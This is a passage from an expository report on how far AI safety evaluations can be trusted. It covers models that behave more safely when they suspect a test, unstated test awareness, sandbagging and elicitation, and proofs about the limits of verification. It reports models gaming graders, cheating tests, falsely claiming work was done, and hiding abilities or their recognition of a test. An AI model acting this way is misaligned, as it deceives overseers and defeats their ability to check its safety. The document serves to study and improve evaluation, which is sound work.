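| Chat in which the model is the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Photograph of the scene | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan of robot commands | 57% | 49% |
| Control loop with text | 9% | 48% |
| Control loop with a simulated arm | 29% | 80% |

DeepSeek suspected a test most often in the first chat setting, where it hardly ever acted unsafely at all. Even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, this uneven mix would have produced unsafe rates of about 28% when it suspected a test and 37% when it did not. The settings therefore account for nearly two thirds of the 15-point difference. The two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test, but the mix of settings may explain part of that difference too.

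### How far the rate in use could differ

The unsafe rate in a test is a weighted average of two rates:

test rate = a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₀

Here a is the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test, u₁ is the unsafe rate in those episodes, and u₀ is the rate in the others. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this is 0.386 × 24.3% + 0.614 × 39.3%, or 33.5%. Suppose that u₁ and u₀ stay the same in use and only the share of suspicious episodes changes, from a to b. Then

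rate in use − test rate = (a − b) × (u₀ − u₁)

If the model never suspects during use that it is being tested, b is 0, the difference is 0.386 × 15, or 5.8 percentage points, and the rate in use would be 39.3%. If it suspects this as often in use as in the test, the difference is 0, even though suspicion still affects its behaviour.

The calculation attributes the whole 15-point difference to suspicion. Allowing for the settings gives a smaller correction. The episodes without suspicion had 159 unsafe outcomes, roughly 6% more than the 150 or so expected from the mix of settings alone. This raises the estimate from 33.5% to only about 35%.

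An error in the labels could matter much more. Alt could count only the suspicion that appeared in the model's reasoning. The data don't rule out that the model silently suspected a test in 200 of the other 405 episodes and was unsafe in 24.3% of them, the same rate as in the episodes where it showed suspicion. About 49 of the 159 unsafe outcomes would then belong to those 200 episodes. The remaining 110 would fall among the other 205, so the true rate without suspicion would be 54%.

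A test that the model always recognises is worse still, because a is then 1 and the test measures only u₁, so u₀ could be anything from 0 to 100%. Testing in the wrong setting can also distort the results more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A company planning to put DeepSeek in charge of a robot arm would be badly misled by the overall rate of 33.5%, because the rate in the simulator was 80%.

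### Whether recognising a test makes a model safer

To correct a test result for a model's awareness of being tested, developers need to know whether that awareness causes the change in behaviour. Several studies have found that the two are correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety. But a blatantly harmful prompt may increase both awareness and refusals, even if awareness has no effect on refusals.

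Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested avoid this problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about work at Apollo Research and elsewhere, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. The talk also describes a test in which Anthropic weakened features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. Weakening some of these features made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more.

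Changing a model's activations in this way is known as *steering*, and it may change more than awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the units in a network that are most active, or least active, when the model writes that it is in a test. Holding 5,000 of these units at their ordinary level almost eliminated such remarks. In the model QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, including in answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The disappearance of the remarks explained only 4–10% of this drop, and the units' direct contribution to refusal explained about half. Because the same units affect both the remarks and refusals, a fall in refusals after steering doesn't show that awareness had been causing them.

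This is strong evidence that the written remark matters little in that model, but weaker evidence about whether recognizing the test matters. The same intervention lowered the score of a probe for unstated awareness, so silent recognition could explain some of the remaining drop. A model trained to behave differently in tests can also keep doing so after the remarks are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, the gap between tests and use was still 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another.

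The apparent purpose of a test may also affect a model's behavior. Zhuang and Aranguri inserted short sentences into Qwen's reasoning, some about a test of its abilities and some about a test of its safety. The model's compliance rate differed by 21.9 percentage points between two of the sentences. The direction of the effect is unclear, because the safety sentences increased compliance according to the paper's results section but led to more refusals according to its discussion.

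Telling a model about its situation also has varied effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models a set of harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in one model by 30 points. These models seem to respond to how serious a request sounds at least as much as to whether it is a test.

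Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate task whose flaws were accidental, so its good conduct in the planted traps did not carry over. These are quick experiments that peralice calls very tentative, but they show a large effect in a recent and very capable model.

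The experiments are evidence that recognising a test changes how some models behave, but they give no general figure for the size of the effect. Developers therefore cannot apply one model's correction to another. Steering a model away from awareness of being tested and repeating the test is also an imperfect remedy. In Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment, steering reduced mentions of ability tests proportionally more than mentions of safety tests, although the safety mentions were associated with far more refusals.

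### Awareness that a model does not state

Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another AI model search its reasoning for remarks about testing. A low count could mean that the model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely mentions them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no such remarks from most open models in scenarios designed to tempt an agent, but this result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

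A model can identify tests more often while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Similarly, Alt found no sign of suspicion in 603 summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, although Anthropic's internal readings for Mythos 5.2, released alongside it, connected awareness to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Those were different tests, so the figures are not directly comparable.

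Researchers cannot reliably tell whether a model recognised a test by asking it afterwards, because the question itself may make it consider the possibility. The source of the prompt isn't enough either, since a model can treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and users sometimes test models themselves. Aranguri has proposed using a model's output probabilities to estimate how likely it was to mention a test, even where it did not. This should catch models that were close to mentioning one, but perhaps not a model that had learned never to do so. A probe might do better, but researchers cannot measure its accuracy without knowing, for each answer, whether the model recognised the test.

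Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply this missing ground truth. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it on edited examples whose answers contained the symbol but whose reasoning mentioned neither the symbol nor tests. The resulting model usually does not mention tests in its reasoning, but it adds § to its answer when it recognises a test.

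The symbol seems to depend on whether the model classifies the interaction as an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers. The rate rose to 94.3% when the instructions described the interaction as an evaluation and fell to zero when they said it was not one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers without any such instructions.

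The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used three kinds of detector, all built on the original model so that none could have learned what the symbol meant:

- The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets.
- The best of 22 readings from the *Jacobian Lens*, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce, reached 0.717.
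- The best reading from an *Activation Oracle*, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632.

All three were close to chance on one of the four datasets. Donnelly and colleagues also picked the best performer of each kind after seeing the results, which inflated the detectors' scores. Nayan and colleagues had found that probes could separate test questions from real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even after rewording. But those probes predicted where a question came from, while Donnelly and colleagues' detectors predicted whether the model had recognised a test. A model's activations can contain clues that a question is a test even when the model hasn't concluded that it is one.

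The organism relies on its own unverified assumption that the symbol appears whenever the model recognises a test. In one set of agent scenarios, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model's instructions said outright that it was being evaluated, so a missing symbol is weak evidence that the model did not recognise a test. The organism also reacts mostly to exam-style questions and much less to signs of a safety test, which matter most for tests of conduct. The result still counts against current detectors, because obvious exam-style clues should have made detection easier than it would be with a real model.

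### Why a low score has several explanations

In tests of ability, *elicitation* is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. Testers can reword the question, provide tools, allow more time or more attempts, or train the model on examples of good work. An honest success shows that the model has the ability. A failure shows only that this attempt to elicit it failed:

| Possible reason for a low score | What would point to it |
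|---|---|
| The question suits the model badly | Other wordings raise the score |
| The model had too little time or too few attempts | The score rises with more of either |
| A filter or a refusal blocked the answer | Logs show which answers are missing |
| The test or its grader is faulty | Experts find good work with low marks |
| The model held back | Some training or change of circumstances brings the ability out |
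| The model lacks the ability | None of the other explanations holds up |

No observation directly supports the last explanation, so testers argue for it by ruling out the others. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly they do this.

A model's measured ability to recognise tests can depend on how the question is worded. In *EvalDetectBench*, which measures this ability, GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction. When asked about the interaction's origin, it identified the same transcripts as tests more than 89% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best combination of questions for each model. Using the same set for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, and the drop differed between models, so it could wrongly make one model look less able than another.

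Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 60 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A developer who tests each problem once may therefore judge a model harmless when an attacker could get what they want by trying repeatedly.

Sometimes a filter or another model responds to a test prompt in place of the model being tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters intercepted some test prompts. In the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these prompts, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which ones. In the interface that most evaluators used, the filter returned a refusal, and they could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. Suppose that Fable 5 would solve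 90% of a set of tasks and the filter blocks a fifth of them at random. Counting blocked tasks as failures gives a score of 72%. If Opus 4.8 solves half of the blocked tasks, the score is 82%. Both scores are lower than the 90% that Fable 5 would solve without the filter, and someone who stole the weights would not face the filter.

Caution can have the same effect as a filter. Some of Alt's tasks had a safe way to do what the operator wanted. When controlling the robot, GPT-6 Astra found and completed it in only 16% of episodes, because it declined or asked a question in the other 84%. The low rate doesn't show that the model was unable to do more of the tasks. All six models in that experiment also ran at low reasoning effort, so their completion rates and unsafe rates don't show what they would do with more reasoning.

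Scores can be too high as well. Hobbhahn describes models that search for the grading script during a test and reason about what the grader will reward. A model that passes by finding the answer key hasn't shown the ability being tested, so testers must also check how it succeeded.

### Testing elicitation on known abilities

Models may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model could learn this from its training, or it could do it to avoid restrictions that it expects a high score to bring. To sandbag only on tests, the model has to distinguish tests of ability from real work. The organism built by Donnelly and colleagues marked nearly every answer on two well-known exam-style benchmarks, which suggests that tests of ability are the easier kind to recognise.

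Researchers can find out whether elicitation would overcome deliberate underperformance by using a model organism with a known hidden ability. They measure the ability first, then train the model to hide it, and see how much of it an elicitation method recovers. Ideally, the people doing the elicitation do not know what is hidden. The result is

share recovered = (score after elicitation − hidden score) / (original score − hidden score)

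If a model originally solved 80% of problems, solved 30% after it was trained to hold back, and solves 70% after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, or 80% of the loss. With a real model, testers see only the score after elicitation and have no original score to compare it with, which is why they need the organism.

Training on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities of Jang and colleagues' model organisms. In a model whose history is unknown, the results of such training are hard to interpret, because it might teach the ability instead of revealing it. The distinction may not matter much for safety, because if a small amount of training produces a dangerous skill, anyone who can train the model can obtain that skill.

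A method's success on model organisms does not by itself show that it will work on other models. An ability that researchers hid with brief, narrow training may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for reasons it acquired throughout its training. By the rule of three, a method that recovered the ability in all 30 organisms tested could still fail on up to about 10% of similar ones, and the model being evaluated may not be similar.

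### Which of these conditions can be checked

Developers can often test whether the setting matters by running the same tasks in chat and in the system they intend to build, as Alt did. A simulator is still a substitute for a real kitchen or laboratory, so any conclusion about the real setting is partly a generalisation. Before release, people can disagree about whether the chosen tasks resemble future use. After release, developers can compare test results with a sample of real interactions, if they can recognise failures.

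Researchers can test the effect of evaluation awareness indirectly by changing what they tell a model about its situation, varying the format of a test, or using model organisms that reveal when they recognise a test. Each method creates a situation that differs from ordinary use, and results so far vary too much between models to support a general rule. If a model recognises every test, never mentions it and behaves well each time, no current method can establish how it would behave if it did not think it was being tested.

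One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a claim that it lacks one is open to dispute. To support such a claim, people who have spent months trying to improve a model's performance can report how much the latest methods added and whether the gains are shrinking. Experiments on models deliberately trained to hide abilities provide indirect evidence that those methods would also work on a model that was holding back. Neither kind of evidence can rule out an ability that a model conceals from every available method and that no one has thought to look for.

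## What no test of behaviour can show

Better tests would solve many of the problems with evaluations, but theorists have proved that some would remain. Some of the proofs establish limits on what anyone can infer from a model's answers, and others establish limits on how efficiently a computer can check a model, even with full access to its weights. Summaries can make both kinds of proof sound broader than they are.

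### Models that pass the same tests

In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analysed testing as a choice between hypotheses about a model. Each hypothesis specifies how the model acts in every possible interaction, and the action may depend on clues about whether the model is in a test. An evaluation covers only a finite set of interactions. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are *indistinguishable* under an evaluation if they give every possible test result D the same probability:

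P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it.

Suppose a model receives three yes-or-no facts about a request and responds either safely or unsafely. There are eight possible inputs and 2⁸, or 256, possible models. Testers try six of the inputs and see six safe responses. This rules out 252 models and leaves four, which differ only on the two untested inputs. Only one of the four is always safe. Repeating the same six tests would not rule out any of the four.

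Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises this example. If two hypotheses agree on every tested interaction and differ elsewhere, no test result can tell them apart. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. This assumption is plausible for large neural networks, which can represent a vast range of behaviour, but it can be false for a restricted class of models. If each model in the example can respond to at most one of the three facts, only eight models are possible. Two tests, one with all three facts true and one with all three false, then identify the safe model, because each of the other seven fails at least one of them. The conclusions testers can draw therefore depend on which models training could have produced, and testers cannot learn this from the tests themselves.

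Models that are indistinguishable in tests can behave very differently outside them. Santos-Grueiro simulated two agents that cross a grid containing lava. One always avoids the lava, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. The test layouts always had guardrails, and the agents failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of 100,000 episodes, respectively. When guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381%.

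Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label after instructions that announced an evaluation and another after instructions that announced real use. It did so every time on new requests. When the announcements were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two thirds. The model had learned to react to particular wording, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed the inconsistent output. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

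### Tests that a model cannot recognise

A model can behave differently in tests only if something it sees differs between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a limit:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

The mutual information between what a model sees and whether it is in a test measures how much the first reveals about the second. It limits how much the model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. If the model's only clue is a signal that is right 55% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.005 nats, and the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has no clue, the mutual information is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both.

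This is why random tests can provide a statistical guarantee. If developers draw 3,000 test cases at random from real use and the model passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the model has the 55% signal, the bound for real use rises to 10.1%. To keep the increase below 0.1 percentage points, the signal would have to be right at most 50.05% of the time.

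*EvalDetectBench* showed that current models recognise tests far better than that. Developers also cannot easily prove that a model has no evidence that it is being tested, because they may have overlooked some.

### Checking every possible input

Developers with access to a model's weights can try to prove that it is safe on every input instead of testing only a few. They specify a range of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then check whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output.

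*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, stated that this problem is NP-complete for feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers once. A problem is in NP if someone given the right evidence, here a bad input, can confirm a yes answer quickly, meaning in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both. No fast method exists for an NP-complete problem unless P = NP, which is an open question.

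The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether a set of variables can each be true or false in a way that satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or c". The network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this expression checks one clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

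The result for each clause equals 1 if at least one of its variables is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the forbidden output is the total it reaches when every clause is satisfied. Some input produces that output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast checker for networks would also solve these puzzles quickly.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the original proof. A network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. If a, b and c are all 1/3, the expression above equals 1 although no variable is true. Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude such inputs, but some remained. They also hadn't shown that a bad input can always be written briefly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.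 *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reaches a similar result from a different problem, about dividing a graph in two.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derived a stricter lower bound on how the checking time grows with a network's depth and number of inputs. It assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then an open conjecture, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The stricter bound has therefore lost its support. The NP-hardness results still stand, because their proofs don't use the hypothesis and a method can be faster than exponential without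 running in polynomial time.

### Hard for some networks, easy for others

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no fast method works for every network, though a particular network may still be easy to check. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either on or off for a given input. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a bad input if one exists. Ten units have at most 1,024 patterns. The networks tested in *Reluplex*, designed to run onboard aircraft, had 300 units each and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of them.

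A small number of inputs can also make checking easy. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, then tried to prove that its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method tracked the range of each value separately and ignored how the values were related. For x between 0 and 1, such a method can only bound x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Agarwal's method certified 49% of the region but was inconclusive when applied to 64% or more.

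Agarwal presents this as confirmation that a perfect and fast checker is impossible, but the method failed because of its approximation. An exact check of this network would be easy, because each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of each piece is enough.

However, hard cases are not just rare accidents. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that exact checking does not become easy when random noise is added to every weight of networks chosen to be as difficult as possible. Because the original networks are chosen for their difficulty, we cannot infer from this result how hard it is to check networks that come from ordinary training.

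Developers can also build systems that are easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests attaching a judge that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's check, whatever the network does, but the system runs more slowly and loses some accuracy. The main difficulty is defining which outputs the judge should reject. Any formal proof of safety also needs a precise definition of a bad output, and nobody has one for misleading research advice, for example.

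Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems can be verified, but argues that general guarantees have to cover the worst case. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, adds that a capable system would seek out the rare situations in which it could cause harm. That is a good reason to care about a network's worst input. But NP-hardness concerns the networks that are hardest to verify, and developers need only one useful network that they can check. So far, such checking is practical only for fairly small components, such as the embedded controllers Agarwal gives as an example.

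### When no algorithm can decide

A stronger result holds for programs with unlimited memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases much of its argument on this result, a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, but not properties of the code itself, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

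No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Suppose a checker could. For any program P that never takes the action itself, we can write a new program that runs P and then takes the action. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

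The theorem applies to *Turing-complete* systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they can read only a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length inputs. Nobody could try them all, but the number is finite, so the question is decidable in principle.

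Limited precision can matter even when inputs can be any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a transformer encoder, a relative of today's language models, accepts at least one input. This problem is undecidable for one expressive class of these networks but decidable for another class that calculates with a fixed number of bits, although deciding it may take a great deal of computation.

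Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system can be checked at one moment, but objects that an advanced system might rewrite itself. No algorithm can decide, for every safe system, whether it will still be safe after its next change, but developers could check each new version before running it or allow only changes proven safe. Both would slow the system's development.

### Proofs that cover less than they claim

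Agarwal also argues that a fast checker that never approves an unsafe system must reject some safe ones, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system defined by one number, θ, which outputs 1 when its input is above θ and counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ at 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot distinguish them. But someone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05. The proof therefore applies to tests of behaviour and not to a checker that reads the weights, although Agarwal presents it as a limit on verification in general.

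Yao claims that checking is intractable even if developers tolerate some errors, but for inputs of m bits the proof covers only error rates below 2^−m, which means fewer than one bad input among all possible inputs. For a 1,000-bit input, that limit is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. Running about 3 billion random tests would be expensive but possible. If none failed, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, whatever the size of the network, provided that the tests matched real use.

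Two of Yao's other arguments fail. In the first, Yao argues that safe networks have measure zero, so random weights would never produce one. But Yao also assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If a network's margin is above the required minimum, it therefore stays above it after any small enough change in the weights, so a whole region of networks around it is also safe. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. In the second argument, Yao describes a model with a secret trigger and claims that finding it takes exponential time. But the trigger is active on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time.

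### What the weights could reveal

Two models that behave differently on even one input must have different weights. The weights therefore contain evidence that could separate the models in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, even if no test of behaviour reveals it. But this evidence is hard to interpret, and Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a feature inside a network reflects lasting alignment rather than a habit confined to tests. The detectors that Donnelly and colleagues tried on their model organism were only modestly better than chance at identifying when it had recognised a test.

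The proofs show that no single algorithm can give the right verdict on every possible program. They do not rule out checking whether a particular finite model meets a given condition. If a model can recognise tests, and nothing limits how it might behave elsewhere, its behaviour in tests cannot show that it will act the same way in use. Nor can it reveal a hidden trigger that the tests never activate. Researchers might be able to check for both conditions if they learn to read the relevant parts of a network, or to build networks that are easier to verify.

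Establishing a model's goals is harder. As Armstrong and Mindermann proved for human preferences, even a complete record of behaviour is compatible with opposite goals. Knowing a fixed model's response to every input would tell us whether it ever produces a forbidden output, but not how it would behave after further training. These theorems also don't cover conditions involving people, such as whether debate judges are reliable or what raters believe about an agent's work.

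## How far expert judgement can support a condition

Some conditions rest only on expert argument. No experiment can show that an ideal debate would find the truth about questions nobody can answer, or that a list of harmful outcomes is complete. A developer who relies on debate or control still has to accept or reject such claims. How much weight an expert's reasons deserve depends partly on whether experts in that field find out when they are wrong.

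### Which experts bear on which conditions

| Field | Condition it bears on | How its experts find their mistakes | What they must still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | A debate protocol rewards true answers if its premises hold | Other people check the proof | Real questions satisfy the premises |
| Cognitive science | Judges and raters make few systematic errors | Experiments use questions with known answers | People err in similar ways on work nobody fully understands |
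| Security engineering | An agent can cause only the harms on a list | Attacks and accidents expose gaps | A more capable agent has no route that people missed |
| Learning theory | Training reaches the honest strategy | Proofs cover simple learners, and experiments test networks | The results extend to the largest networks |

Proofs are the easiest of these to check, although the first version of prover-estimator debate still contained a wrong definition of stability. The last column is harder in every field, because experts have to go beyond the cases they learned from.

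Assessing debate's assumptions requires expertise from at least three of these fields. A complexity theorist can vouch for the rules but has no special insight into whether judges share a misconception. A psychologist who studies judges cannot say whether training will find the honest strategy.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Researchers at UK AISI doubt that expertise in alignment itself is reliable enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, and each generation helps to show that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The researchers assume that the agents doing this work are not scheming either, so they are concerned with errors other than sabotage.

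Some research tasks are *crisp*, such as checking a proof, where experts reliably agree on whether it is valid. Others are *fuzzy*, meaning that nobody can state clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues focus on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically wrong.

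Whole fields have made such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test. In psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, repeated testing has been less effective at correcting errors. In alignment, researchers may discover that an assessment was overoptimistic only after a dangerous system has been released, when it would be too late.

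Deciding what a proxy shows is one task that is hard to supervise. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do great harm, so they measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge how much the result shows about its alignment. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents working on ten measurable failures and calls the results early positive signals. It also acknowledges two gaps whose importance someone has to judge: such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in the real world, and the company did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

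### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research, mainly because of how developers train the agents. If training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. More training of the same kind could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

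Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who noticed the filename could fix it in seconds. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, and they could recognise a test from similar clues that a reviewer would never check.

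Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and hurried reviewers catch less. Some arguments about very capable systems may use concepts that people cannot follow at all. If agents begin to design the measures of success as well as the experiments, a flaw in one measure will affect every later project that tries to score better on it.

These arguments concern likely causes, not measured error rates, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research *could* contain more errors than reviewed human research. They have evidence that current models misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both failures are fairly easy to catch, but the worry is about failures that are hard to catch. One of their proposed experiments would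 directly measure how well reviewers find such failures. A red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with an agent's help.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Suppose we start with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

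But suppose that all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent would produce these results as readily as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then

0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 17%

to the nearest percentage point. A hundred more papers that used the same theory could not lower it any further. The best use of an expert's time would be to examine the theory, because the 17% depends almost entirely on how likely it is to be wrong.

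We know about the shared assumption in this example, but in practice reviewers may not notice it, especially if they hold it themselves. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but a map can include only the dependencies that somebody has recognised. Developers could also ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which leaves fewer dependencies to map, but they would have to trust the agent's view of which papers matter.

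Better oversight methods don't yet remove the problem. Debate breaks a question into smaller ones, but some of these still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to a real model. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the question is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. It is not yet known whether people do so in alignment research.

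### Claims that experiments can correct

A more hopeful view of automated research distinguishes empirical claims from conceptual ones by how people can check them. Researchers can test the predictions of an empirical claim, test rival explanations and slowly converge. People have evaluated such work well in physics and biology, and much alignment research is empirical, including experiments on model organisms and reward hacking. People can only think and argue about a conceptual claim. Disagreements about such claims last for generations in philosophy, and forecasts of the distant future are no easier to settle.

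How far expert judgement can support a condition depends on how the claim can be checked, not on the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions. A claim can also become testable over time. Whether a trained model might pretend to be aligned was once a purely theoretical question, but researchers can now study parts of it in the laboratory.

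On this view, developers should automate empirical work first and use it to improve their methods for checking everything else. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments that test debate on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues would object that apparently empirical work involves many judgement calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous result. The two sides disagree about how often later experiments would expose a bad decision like these before anyone relied on it.

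Arguable conditions are conceptual by definition, and people's track record is weakest on conceptual questions. Experts can reduce how much they have to argue by splitting a condition into parts and testing the parts they can. For example, if an experiment measures how often judges miss planted errors in research plans, experts only have to argue that real errors resemble the planted ones.

### What 77% agreement says about experts

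*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how well alignment researchers judge work that has no ground truth. The study tested whether AI models could predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate the figure for human experts at 77%.

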